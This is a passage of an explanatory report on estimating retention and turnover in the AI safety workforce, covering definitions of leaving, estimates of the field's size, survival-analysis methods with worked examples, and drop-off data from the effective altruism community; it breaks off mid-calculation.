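# Estimating retention and turnover in the AI safety workforce

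## What it means to stay in AI safety work or leave it

AI safety is work that aims to reduce serious risks from artificial intelligence, such as the use of AI to build weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. The AI safety workforce is the people whose main paid or grant-funded work has that aim, whether they do research, work on governance (laws, standards and company policy) or support the people who do. Funders and directors of training programmes spend money to bring more people in, and they want to know how many stay. No one publishes a reliable estimate of what share of the people who start AI safety work this year will still be doing it in five years. One obstacle is that "still doing it" has several reasonable meanings, which lead to different numbers.

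AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR test models for dangerous abilities, universities host research groups, and governments run bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some researchers work independently on grants. Newcomers often begin with a part-time course or a conversation with a career adviser, then apply for a fellowship, typically a few months of funded research under a mentor. MATS is a well-known example. Companies also offer fellowships, such as OpenAI's for external researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

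### Four kinds of leaving

A person can leave a job, an employer, the field, or the community around the field. Someone who moves from research to management in the same nonprofit has left a job. Someone who leaves that nonprofit to do similar work at a government institute has left an employer. A person leaves the field only when they stop doing AI safety work altogether, for example to join a bank. Membership in the community is less clearly defined. Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. A researcher can stop going to its events and answering its surveys while keeping the same safety job, and a software engineer with no safety job can attend every conference.

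An organisation's turnover rate can be much higher than the rate at which its staff leave the field. If an organisation averages 50 staff over a year and ten leave, seven of them for other AI safety jobs, its turnover rate is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, while its field exit rate is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. If both rates held for five years, about 33 of every 100 people who started there would still be with the organisation, and about 73 would still be in the field. A director who has to refill posts needs the turnover rate, but a funder who used it as the rate of leaving the field would overstate that rate by a factor of more than three.

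The employer can count the ten departures from its payroll records. It can learn that seven of those people stayed in the field only by finding out where they went, and few employers have much reason to keep asking. Payroll records also miss people who move to work unrelated to safety within the same organisation. If two more of the 50 had done this, turnover would still be 20% and field exit would be 10%.

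Well-publicised resignations can also be mistaken for exits from the safety workforce. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, credited the post, which drew 159 million views, with putting existential risk at the centre of public conversation. But Coxon had spent the previous three years on pretraining research, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. Unless pretraining counts as safety work, he left an employer but not the safety workforce, and he will be a new entrant if he takes a safety job next.

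### Hard cases

Most people are easy to classify as having stayed in AI safety work or left it. The cases below can each be classified in more than one way, so anyone who wants to publish a retention rate has to decide how to count them first.

A safety researcher who moves to capabilities work, meaning work that makes models more powerful, leaves the field on the day she moves because her main work no longer aims to reduce risk. This is true even if she stays at the same AI company with the same job title. But a good deal of work both reduces risk and improves capabilities. Research on getting models to follow instructions, for example, makes them safer and easier to sell, and two colleagues on one team may describe it differently. The least bad test is probably whether the person says that more than half of their working time is meant to reduce risk, which an outsider cannot learn from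 a staff page.

A PhD student with a stipend and a thesis on AI safety is in the workforce, since the stipend pays for safety research, so someone who quits a safety nonprofit to start such a PhD has only changed employer. For people who enter through short training, such as a four-month fellowship, it is cleaner to measure time in the field from the first job, grant or funded degree after the training than from its first day. Otherwise, every fellow who finished without an offer would count as leaving a field they had never entered. Those fellows are better captured by the placement rate, the share of a programme's alumni who obtain a job in the field.

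Independent researchers often have gaps between grants. Treating every gap as an exit would make them look far less committed than salaried staff who do the same work, so a grace period is needed. Six months is a reasonable choice. Researchers who start a new grant or job within six months count as having stayed throughout, and those who don't count as having left when their last grant ended. Three or twelve months would also be defensible, and anyone who publishes a figure should state which period they used. Nobody can classify the most recent gaps until the grace period has ended. People on parental or medical leave count as part of the workforce for as long as their employer holds the post open.

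Someone who leaves and comes back should be counted differently depending on the measure. Suppose she starts in January 2021, leaves for a technology company in January 2023 and returns to safety work in January 2025. She is absent at the three-year mark and present at the five-year mark. The funder's question is about who is doing the work in five years, so there she counts as retained. An annual exit rate should count her 2023 departure as an exit and exclude her two years away from the time during which she could have left. Both treatments are correct, but mixing them in one figure is a mistake. Because people can return, a cohort's retention rate can rise from one year to the next.

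Job titles are a poor guide to who is in the AI safety workforce, which includes only people whose main work is AI safety. A computer science professor whose group works mainly on keeping AI systems under human control is included, even if the word "safety" appears nowhere on the department's website. A professor who spends one day a week on the subject is excluded, but would add 0.2 to a count of full-time equivalents (FTEs), in which two half-time workers count as one.

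Two definitions that both sound sensible can sort the same people quite differently. Under an employer rule, a person is in the field if their employer is on a list of organisations that do AI safety work. A researcher who looks up old contacts on LinkedIn is likely to end up using something like this. Under a work rule, a person is in the field if their main paid or grant-funded work aims to reduce serious risks from AI, with the allowances for gaps and leave described above. Imagine eight people who were all doing AI safety work three years ago:

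| Situation today | Employer rule | Work rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from safety to capabilities at the same AI company | In | Out |
| Writing a funded safety PhD in a computer science department | Out | In |
| Four months past the end of a grant, and starts a new one next month | Out | In |
| On parental leave from a safety nonprofit | In | In |
| Back at a safety nonprofit after two years elsewhere | In | In |
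| Professor working mainly on safety, with no safety label | Out | In |
| Now studying AI and copyright at a broad AI policy centre on the list | In | Out |
| Operations manager at a safety nonprofit | In | In |

The employer rule and the work rule disagree about five of the eight people. The shares they give, five in eight and six in eight, are close only because the errors run in both directions. Those errors would cancel less in a group with more academics or more staff at AI companies. The work rule better matches what funders want to know, but the employer rule is much easier to apply, and most of the available figures, including those for the size of the field, are based on it.

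### How large the field is

Calculating an exit rate requires knowing how many people could have left. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed public count. It estimates that the field had about 1,100 FTEs in September 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its estimate for 2022 is 400 FTEs, 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

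McAleese estimated the number of FTEs at each organisation and added up the estimates. He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and drew on data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. He then visited each organisation's website. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and that each final number was "an intuitive guess" based on these. For large companies, he worked partly from research agendas and outputs. More than half of the technical organisations on his list have five FTEs or fewer. At organisations that small, an error of one or two people is large, and one resignation from a five-person group is a turnover of 20%.

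A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group on the list, objected that this measures the number of people at AI safety organisations, not the number working on AI safety. Many academics work on AI safety more or less full time without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. He added that many Chinese groups were missing, and that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, while the list showed 10. McAleese agreed with the main point and said that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and that he might add an "other" category to reduce the undercount.

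Some errors make the estimate too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed at 25 FTEs, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI, which would make the figure about six. McAleese said he had guessed the relevant fraction at each broad organisation and might have guessed too high in some cases. The critic from the Center for Human-Compatible AI expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting, and that seems right. A LessWrong commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years had all been upward, and suggested that the current number might therefore be too low by 50–100%. McAleese said he had revised the figures because he had added organisations and changed how he filled in earlier years.

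In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation began with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he gave each organisation its current size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it was founded. The 2025 data therefore shows people joining or leaving an organisation only when it opens or closes, and even closures can mislead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is on the technical list as an organisation of 10 FTEs that closed in 2024, and on the non-technical list as an advocacy organisation of five founded in the same year. The institute had changed its line of work, so an employee who stayed through the change left a job but remained with the same employer and in the same field.

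Counts of safety staff at AI companies differ even more. McAleese lists 85 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, plus 20 in governance at the last two, for a total of 105. Olson's March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. The summary notes that "safety" is undefined in the tally, so the figure may include red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and the moderation of harmful content. Six months of hiring could explain part of the gap between 105 and 373, but xAI explains very little of it, since its safety team reportedly has two or three people. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in who is counted as safety staff. Replacing McAleese's company figure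 with Olson's would raise his total to nearly 1,400.

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a higher estimate of "a few thousand people" focused on the most important risks from advanced AI, but does not itemise it. It says 1,100 may be an undercount because that figure covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. The closest to a full count for 2026 is a project described in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), whose author spent several weeks that spring estimating the headcount and spending of every AI safety organisation for MATS, mostly from public information. The notes leave the totals for a formal MATS report. Because this project also starts from organisations, it may well miss academics who don't call their work AI safety.

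An alternative is to count people by the tasks they do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this for the much larger American workforce that builds AI systems. It defined the relevant jobs by the skills they require and their direct contribution to technical development, trained a classifier to recognise them in job postings from 2010 to February 2026, and estimated the size of the workforce from employee profiles. A similar study of AI safety could find people at employers that no one would think to list, but it would still miss a professor whose profile does not mention safety.

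Uncertainty about the field's size distorts retention estimates most when the exits and the denominator come from different populations. Suppose someone follows the staff of the organisations on McAleese's list and finds 66 field exits in a year. Dividing by 1,100 gives an exit rate of 6%. Dividing by 3,000, one reading of "a few thousand", gives 2.2%, but this second figure is meaningless because nobody looked for exits among the other 1,900 people. Using FTEs adds a similar but smaller mismatch, because exits are counted in people, and 1,100 FTEs are more than 1,100 people if some of them work part time.

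## Calculating an exit rate from incomplete career records

Even when the exits and the denominator come from the same people, an exit rate is hard to calculate because most careers in a young field are unfinished. Nobody can know whether someone who started AI safety work last year and is still doing it will stay for five years. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and the methods they use, called survival analysis, suit careers just as well. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) is a standard introduction written for cancer researchers.

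The calculations are easiest to follow on one small, fictional data set. Suppose 100 people entered AI safety work, 40 of them exactly three years ago and 60 exactly one year ago. In their first year, 12 of the 100 left the field, five from the older group and seven from the newer one. Of the 35 people remaining in the older group, four left in their second year and two in their third. Today 29 of the older group and 53 of the newer group are still in the field, and nobody who left has come back.

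### Retention, turnover and exits per person-year

The simplest measure is the retention rate of a cohort, a group of people who entered in the same period:

Retention after t years = people in the field t years after entry ÷ people who entered

Three-year retention for the older group is 29 ÷ 40, or 72.5%. One-year retention for the newer group is 53 ÷ 60, or 88%. These rates are not comparable because they cover different lengths of time, and the newer group has no three-year rate yet.

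Turnover describes an organisation and has a different denominator:

Turnover rate = departures in a period ÷ average headcount in that period

Employers need a rule for what counts as a departure. For the US government's monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* (2026) counts everyone who comes off the payroll during the month as a separation. This includes people who quit, are laid off or are dismissed, as well as retirements, deaths and transfers to other locations. A researcher who moves from a company's San Francisco office to its London office is therefore a separation. The survey does not count contractors and consultants at the place where they work, and it misses independent researchers on grants because they are not on a payroll.

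The official American rates are also monthly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* (2026) defines even the "annual average" rate as the year's separations divided by the sum of twelve monthly employment figures, so it is still a rate per month. The Bureau put total separations at 3.6% in August 2023, a pace of about 43% a year. A safety nonprofit with annual turnover of 20% is losing staff at less than half that pace, but comparing 20% directly with 3.6% would make its turnover look unusually high.

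To measure exits from the field when people have been in it for different lengths of time, divide by person-years:

Annual exit rate = field exits ÷ person-years during which people could have left

When exact leaving dates are missing, a reasonable convention is to assume that each leaver left halfway through the year. In the first year, 88 people contributed a full year and 12 contributed half a year, which makes 94 person-years. The second year adds 33 person-years (31 full years and 4 half years), and the third adds 30 (29 full years and 2 half years). Dividing the 18 exits by the total of 157 person-years gives an exit rate of 11.5% a year.

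A retention rate can also be turned into a yearly figure. If R is retention after t years, written as a fraction, then:

Annual exit = 1 − R^(1/t)

The older group's three-year retention of 72.5% gives an annual exit rate of 1 − 0.725^(1/3), or 10.2%. Dividing the 27.5% who left by three would give 9.2%, which is too low because the group shrinks each year. The formula assumes that the risk of leaving is the same every year. If the risk varies, 10.2% is a kind of average that may not match any actual year.

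The two annual figures, 11.5% and 10.2%, differ for two reasons. First, a rate per person-year is always a little higher than the share of people who leave within a year, because the pool shrinks during the year. At a constant 11.5 exits per 100 person-years, about 10.8% of the people present in January would have left by the end of the year. Second, because of the newer group, 94 of the 157 person-years are first years, when these people were most likely to leave.

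### Why a snapshot makes retention look high

Of the 100 people who entered, 82 are in the field today, so the snapshot share is 82%. This is about nine points above the older group's three-year retention because the snapshot combines people who have had three years to leave with a larger group who have had one.

The faster a field grows, the more the snapshot share overstates five-year retention. Imagine two fields in which exactly 10% of people leave each year, so that five-year retention is 59% in both. In one, the same number of people enter every year for five years. In the other, the intake doubles each year. A year after the last intake, the snapshot share is 74% in the steady field and 83% in the growing one, because people in the growing field have had less time to leave, on average. If recruitment levelled off, the growing field's snapshot share would drop over the next few years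 even if the exit rate stayed at 10%. By McAleese's estimate, AI safety nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025, so a snapshot share for the field probably overstates its five-year retention by a wide margin.

Mixing cohorts can also make retention appear to rise over time. *Obtaining a PhD in Portugal* looked for doctoral graduates at Portuguese research institutions and located 58% of those who were five years past the degree and 89% of those who were twenty years past it. A good part of this rise comes from a change in who was counted, rather than from people returning to research. Only the earliest graduates had reached the twenty-year mark, and the study had located 75% of them at five years, compared with close to 50% of later cohorts.

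### Using careers that are still going on

The 53 newer people who are still in the field have each stayed for at least a year, but nobody knows how much longer they will stay. Statisticians call such records censored. Counting these 53 as people who stayed and dropping them from the calculation both give wrong estimates. Counting them gives the snapshot share of 82%. Dropping them leaves 29 people who stayed for three years and 18 who left, which gives 29 ÷ 47, or 62%. This is too low because it excludes the newer group's stayers but still includes its leavers.

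The usual solution comes from Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. They split time into short intervals, worked out the share of people who got through each interval among those known to have started it, and multiplied the shares together. Each person counts for as long as there is a record of them and then drops out of the calculation. For the 100 people it goes like this:

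| Year in the field | Followed from the start of the year | Left during the year | Record ends at the end of the year | Share who stayed | Estimated retention so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 53 | 88/100 | 88% |
| 2 | 35 | 4 | 0 | 31/35 | 78% |
| 3 | 31 | 2 | 29 | 29/31 | 73% |

Estimated three-year retention is 0.88 × 31/35 × 29/31, or 72.9%, which is equivalent to an exit rate of 10.0% a year. The newer group affects only the estimate of first-year retention.

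Kaplan and Meier's own illustration has the same structure. They imagined testing 100 items from the start of 1955 and another 1,000 from a year later. By the end of 1956, 15 of the original 100 had survived for two years. Across both samples, 25.5% of items survived their first year. Half of the first-year survivors from the original 100 also survived their second, so the estimated two-year survival rate is 12.7%. Dropping the 250 newer items that were still working would have given 15 ÷ 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier called "an absurd result".

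In the career example, the method barely changes the answer, since the older group alone gives 72.5%. It matters more when the older group is small, as in a training programme that began with ten people and now takes a hundred.

The estimate depends on two assumptions. One is that people whose records stop are as likely to leave afterwards as people whose records continue. That is safe for the 53, whose records stop only because they run up to today. It is much less safe for someone who deletes a LinkedIn profile or stops answering emails, because leaving the field may be the reason. As a check, *Survival Analysis Part IV* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) suggests running the calculation twice, once counting such people as leavers and once as stayers.

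The other assumption is that recent entrants will behave in their later years as earlier entrants did. In the example, first-year exits were similar, at 12.5% in the older group and 11.7% in the newer one, but with only five and seven exits, there could easily be a large difference that the data don't show. *Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) found a large difference between cohorts of academic scientists a decade apart. It used Kaplan–Meier estimates to follow 142,776 scientists who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010, in 38 mostly rich countries, and counted those who stopped publishing as having left. After nine years, about 55% of the 2000 cohort were still publishing, compared with 42% of the 2010 cohort. A forecast for the 2010 cohort based on the 2000 cohort would therefore have been about 13 percentage points too high. People who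 entered AI safety in 2018, when there were few jobs and little public interest, may be a similarly poor guide to people who enter now.

### People who left before anyone was looking

A survey of the 82 people in the field today would include 29 with three years' experience and 53 with one, but nobody who had left, however many there were. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about retention by asking current staff when they started. This problem, often called survivor bias, affects any recent list, such as a current staff directory or this year's conference attendees.

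A less obvious version arises when a study starts following people partway through their careers. Suppose a researcher had started two years after the older group entered the field, recruited the 31 people who were still in it, and followed them for a year, during which two left. The 94% who stayed (29 of 31) is a retention rate for the third year only. Reporting it as the rate for the first three years would overstate retention, because it leaves out the nine people who left during the first two years, when the risk of leaving was highest.

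The records of the 31 are still useful. Kaplan and Meier allowed for people who come under observation late by counting them only from that point. Here, these records would supply the third-year share, 29/31, and the shares for the first two years would have to come from people followed since entry. A survey that starts this year can therefore include veterans if it records when each of them entered the field and excludes their years before the survey, when it could not have recorded anyone leaving.

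### Extending an early rate over a career

In the example, 12% of people left in the first year, 11.4% of those remaining left in the second, and 6.5% of those still remaining left in the third. If the first-year rate continued for ten years, 28% of entrants (0.88^10) would remain. If the rate instead stayed at 6.5% from the fourth year on, 46% would remain after ten years. The records cover only three years and the third-year rate is based on two departures, so there is too little data to tell which forecast is more accurate.

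A group's annual exit rate can fall even if no individual becomes less likely to leave. Suppose half of all entrants have a 20% chance of leaving each year and the other half have a 4% chance, and that these chances never change. In the first year, 12% of the group leaves. The people with the higher chance of leaving tend to go sooner, so in the tenth year only 6.6% of those remaining leave, and 39% of the original entrants are left at the end of that year. Applying the first-year rate to all ten years would have predicted 28%. A mixture like this is quite plausible for AI safety, because many people probably try the field for a year to see whether it suits them.

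The risk of leaving does not always fall from the start, however. Kwiek and Szymula's yearly counts for the 2000 cohort, with men and women combined, give a risk of 4.7% in the first year, 8.0% in the third and 4.5% in the twelfth. If the first-year rate had held for ten years, 62% would still have been publishing, and at the third-year rate 43% would have been. The actual figure was 52%. The first-year rate is low partly because the study included only people with at least two papers, which excluded many who left at once. In the 2010 cohort, the yearly risk stayed between 9% and 11% from the second year to the ninth, with no lasting fall.

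So analysts should report a rate from the early years for those years only. If they need a ten-year figure and have three years of data, they should give a range of forecasts and state what each assumes about the later years.

### People who return, and people who leave for different places

The Kaplan–Meier calculation above does not account for people who return to the field. Applied to each person's first departure, it estimates the share of people who have never left, but a funder would also count those who left and came back as retained.

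A model that accounts for people returning to the field needs at least three states: people who have never left, people who are away, and people who have returned. Suppose 10% of those in the field leave each year, and 15% of those who are away return each year. After five years, 59 out of 100 entrants would never have left, but 69 would be in the field, counting those who had returned. After ten years, the figures would be 35 and 62. Keeping returners separate also allows their exit rate to differ from that of people who have never left. Fitting such a model requires the dates of each departure and each return, and few sources are likely to have both.

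Recent gaps in publishing can look like exits even in very large datasets. Kwiek and Szymula had records up to 2022 and counted scientists as having left only if they had published nothing after 2018. Even so, the yearly risk of leaving in the 2000 cohort rose from 4.8% in the fifteenth year to 7.2% in the nineteenth, the last before the cut-off. Some of those scientists were probably between papers and will publish again. If an exit rate for AI safety rises in its most recent year, it may likewise include people who have not left.

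Clark and colleagues warn that the usual Kaplan–Meier calculation overestimates each kind of exit when the other kinds are treated as censored records. In a study of moves from safety to capabilities work, it would treat people who left for a bank as if they could still have left for a capabilities team. If half of the leavers in each year of the example had gone to capabilities work, this method would put that share at 14.2% over three years, and the share who went elsewhere at 14.2% as well. These add up to 28.4%, more than the estimated 27.1% who left for any reason. The correct figure for each is half of 27.1%, found by adding up the estimated share of the original entrants who left for that destination in each year.

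### Putting an interval on a small sample

A retention rate based on 100 people is quite uncertain. Kaplan and Meier gave an approximate standard error for their estimate, similar to one that Major Greenwood had derived for actuaries' tables. For each year, take the number who left and divide it by the number at the start of the year times the number who stayed. Add these up, take the square root and multiply by the retention estimate:

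0.729 × √(12/(100 × 88) + 4/(35 × 31) + 2/(31 × 29)) = 0.062

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 61% to 85%. This corresponds to an annual exit rate of 5% to 15%. The older group alone would have given 59% to 86%, so the 60 newer people narrow the interval only slightly. Adding more people in their first year would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 35 people followed into later years. The interval accounts for chance but not for misclassified jobs or a biased list.

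Many AI safety organisations are so small that nobody leaves the field in a given year. An observed rate of zero has a standard error of zero under the usual formula, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximations do not work in this case. But an upper limit is easy to find. If each person has a probability p of leaving, the chance that none of n people leaves is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

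95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten people the bound is 26%, for 40 it is 7.2% and for 100 it is 3.0%. An organisation of ten that lost nobody last year could therefore still have a typical exit rate of about a quarter of its staff per year. For samples of more than 30, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut 3/n, which was offered to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If the risk of leaving is roughly constant, person-years can replace people in the calculation, so ten people who all stay for four years provide about as much evidence as 40 people who stay for one.

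The upper bound is a poor planning figure, even for a cautious planner. If the director of that ten-person organisation assumed an annual exit rate of 26%, she would expect only 22% of her staff to be in the field after five years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions against using such bounds in later calculations and recommends combining the data with other evidence. If similar organisations lose about 10% of their people to other fields each year, the director could count that as one exit among ten people and add her own record of none among ten. The combined estimate is one in 20, or 5%, and at that rate about 77% of her staff would remain after five years. The result depends heavily on the assumed 10%, so she should publish that figure with it.

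## What effective altruism community data show about drop-off

The director in the last example had to assume a rate at which similar organisations lose people. One possible source for that rate is the effective altruism community, which has measured drop-off among its members since 2014 and through which many people came to AI safety. Drop-off means no longer taking part in a community, as seen in surveys, events or pledges.

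Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* follows the movement's surveys from 2015 to 2024 and finds that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes that steadily gained priority. But the movement also includes people who work on global poverty and people who donate part of their pay from ordinary jobs. The movement's figures are historical evidence about a related population, and many describe people who joined before 2015, when few AI safety jobs existed.

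### Members who go silent

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities for life. According to Wildeford in *EA Survey 2018*, the organisation reported in 2014 that 1.7% of its members left each year and another 4.7% went silent, meaning it had not heard from them for two years. It estimated that 5.8% stopped giving each year, which is less than the sum of the two, presumably because it thought some silent members were still giving. At that rate, 74% of members would remain after five years (0.942^5). Nobody had followed members for five years to check, and Wildeford thought that extrapolating from a single year's trend probably gave too high a figure.

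The estimate depends mostly on how many of the silent members are still giving. Based on the same records, five-year retention would be 92% if all of them were and 72% if none were. In a spreadsheet for its 2015 fundraising, Giving What We Can assumed that 3.1% of members a year went silent and stopped giving. This brought the total assumed loss to 4.8% a year, which would leave 78% of members after five years.

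Missing data is a bigger problem when the question is whether members kept the pledge in a particular year. Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* covers the 386 people who had joined before 2014. The organisation could confirm that 173 of them (45%) met their pledge that year. Among the 200 who had recorded both their income and their donations, 80% had met it. The other 186 had not supplied enough data, so the true figure could be almost anywhere between 45% and 80%. The organisation knew of only 22 members who had ever left, so anyone counting only announced departures would have concluded that almost everybody stays.

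A decade later there was enough data to follow pledgers over time. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that about 59% of pledgers record a donation in their first year and about 30% do so after five years. The fitted curve, with t as the number of years since the pledge, is:

Share recording donations = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

The share of pledgers recording donations is 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five, so most of the fall comes early. The 29% figure understates five-year retention because 41% of pledgers recorded nothing even in the first year. For every 100 people recording donations at the start, about 49 are doing so five years later. People who pledged from about 2015 onwards have also stopped recording sooner than earlier pledgers, which is a reason not to forecast from the earliest cohorts.

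Recording a donation is optional, and several pledgers have said publicly that they keep giving without recording it. Whitfield's team tried to find out how common this is. About 65% of people who had pledged before 2023 recorded no donations that year. The team surveyed a sample of these non-recorders. About 10% replied, and slightly more than half of those said they had donated. If those replies had been typical, nearly 70% of all pledgers would have been giving. The team then followed up with people who had not replied, and everyone who responded with a usable figure had given nothing. Whitfield then estimated that only about 5% of the non-recorders had donated, which would mean that about 40% of all pledgers were giving.

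So few people answered the second request that, even if they were a random sample, as many as 46% of the non-respondents could have been donating. Whitfield argues that the true share is much closer to zero because donors would have been more willing to reply. That seems right, and former AI safety workers may be just as reluctant to tell a funder they have left. Most of those who answered the second request said they meant to give again or had no income that year, so their year without donations may be more like a researcher's gap between grants than an exit.

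Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that pledgers overall drop off faster than the organisation had previously estimated. Those who took a temporary trial pledge before the lifelong one stay at much higher rates, probably in part because people who find that giving doesn't suit them can stop before they count as lifelong pledgers. An AI safety retention rate that starts at the first job after a fellowship will be higher for the same reason, since people who find that the work doesn't suit them can leave before they are counted.

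### Matching people across surveys

The EA Survey is a questionnaire for anyone who identifies with effective altruism. Wildeford used it to estimate retention in two ways and got very different answers.

One estimate of retention is based on joining dates. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined effective altruism in 2014 or earlier, which is 59% of the 2014 total. Wildeford concluded that roughly 60% of people stay for four to five years.

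Matching email addresses across surveys gives another estimate of drop-off. Of the people who gave an address in 2015, 16% used the same one in the 2017 survey and 15% did so in 2018. Of those who gave one in 2017, 27% used it again in 2018.

To be matched, people have to stay in the movement, answer the survey again and give the same address. Suppose 80% of the 2017 respondents were still involved in 2018, 60% of these answered again, and 60% of those gave the same address. The match rate would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 29%, close to the observed 27%, even though only a fifth of people had left. The 2015 group also suggests that departures are not the main cause of the low rates. Its match rate barely changed between the second year and the third, whereas heavy departures would have kept lowering it.

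Comparing joining dates avoids the trouble with addresses, but the people counted in 2018 need not be the people who answered in 2014. A member who joined in 2012, ignored the 2014 survey and answered the 2018 one makes up for somebody who left. What the method measures is:

Ratio of respondents = retention × (share of members answering in 2018 ÷ share of members answering in 2014)

If the survey reached the same share of members both times, retention was 59%. If it reached 40% of them in 2014 and 30% in 2018, retention was 79%, and with those shares reversed it was 44%. Long-standing members may well tire of the survey, which would make 59% too low, but better publicity for the 2018 survey would make it too high. Wildeford considers this method the more accurate of the two, and it is, but the plausible range around 60% is wide.

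The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that runs the movement's conferences and online forum, repeated the matching in 2021 with better data. Its event applications, its forum and a donation site now shared one login, so changes of address mattered less. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021) counts people as retained if they did any of several things, such as attending an event, reading a forum post while logged in or answering the EA Survey. Among 1,091 people who had attended an online conference in 2020, 56% were retained by this measure. The figure was 68% for 2,347 forum readers and 70% for the 129 conference attendees who worked at effective altruism organisations.

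The researcher then used LinkedIn, staff pages and personal knowledge to look up the 39 of those 129 employees whom the automatic match had missed. Sixteen still had the same job, five had moved to another job in the movement, and eight were known to be involved in some other way. Three had never really been employees, and one could not be found. Only six seemed to have left, which raised the estimated retention rate over roughly a year from 70% to 95.3%.

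Of the 39 people who had disappeared from the community's records, 29 were still working in the movement or otherwise involved. This is the study's most useful result for estimating exits from a profession using community data. The 95.3% figure is less useful because the researcher did not check the jobs of the 90 people who had matched automatically, so someone who had left to work at a bank but still read the forum would count as retained.

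### How engaged people were at the start

Other estimates follow named people, which avoids the matching problem but limits the samples to a few dozen. In 2018, a member who had worked for four effective altruism organisations checked whether 38 people he had met in his first year, about five years earlier, were still involved. He included only people who had identified with the movement for at least six months, had taken some action, such as signing the pledge or running a local group, and had stayed in touch with him. Of the 16 who had been highly committed, at a level he compared to giving away half their income, nine still were. Of the 22 less committed people, whom he compared to 10% donors, eight had stayed at that level.

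The highly committed did better, although with such small groups the difference could easily be chance. A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as leaving. Seven of the 16 highly committed people dropped below that level, but about five of them moved to the lower level and only about two left altogether. The five-year loss among the highly committed is therefore 44% if cutting back counts and about 12% if it does not. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who goes from full-time to one day a week has left the workforce as defined here, but a colleague might well say she is still around. The count probably also understates losses, because people tend to lose touch with friends who leave a movement.

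Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours reviewed this count and several others in 2020 and added a new one. People counted as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and pursuing work it considers high-impact. The new sample came from the attendee list of a weekend retreat that the Centre for Effective Altruism held in 2014. Todd and his colleagues classified the 69 people on the list from personal knowledge and checked unclear cases against their records. They treated people as still involved if they were doing at least the equivalent of keeping the Giving What We Can pledge. The list also marked who had been staff or speakers in 2014, so they did not have to judge from memory who had been most engaged.

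| Group in 2014 | People | Dropped out by 2020 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the list | 69 | about 10 | 14% |
| Staff | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Speakers | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Everyone except speakers | 45 | about 9 | 20% |

These groups are too small to estimate the rates precisely. Seeing none of 14 staff leave is compatible with a true six-year departure rate of up to 19%, by the earlier formula for zero exits. If speakers were no more likely to stay than anyone else, there would still be about a 7% chance that at most one of them would drop out. The difference is suggestive and fits the other evidence.

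The review also shows that estimates of drop-off depend heavily on who judges whether someone has dropped out. In 2018 an anonymous commenter estimated that four of the 17 people on the Centre's original 2011 team had dropped out after six and a half years. Todd counted three after nine years, with another two less involved, even though he thought one person had probably left since the 2018 estimate. About 14% of another organisation's early staff dropped out over six years, which is a similar rate.

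From this evidence and a sample of people 80,000 Hours had advised, Todd estimated the share of people at each level of engagement who would become less involved over five years. He estimated 10% for about 500 highly engaged people with many friends or colleagues in the movement, and 20% for the 2,000 most engaged, whose commitment roughly matched that of a typical employee of an effective altruism organisation. His estimates were 30% for enthusiasts without close social ties and 40% for Giving What We Can members who were otherwise not very involved. These are judgements informed by the samples, and he described them as not especially robust. They include people who cut back as well as people who left.

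The Centre's 95.3% retention rate only weakly supports the 20% estimate, which is equivalent to keeping 95.6% of people each year. Six departures among 129 people are compatible with a true annual departure rate of about 2% to 10%. The Centre also counted only people who had left, while Todd included people who had cut back. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* notes that it would take a sample of 185 to detect a fall in retention from 95% to 90%, a doubling of the departure rate.

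Todd also extended his estimate for the most engaged group over a whole career. He supposed that 10% would drop out in the first five years, 7% of those remaining in the next five, and 15% of those still remaining between years 10 and 30. Multiplying the shares who stay gives:

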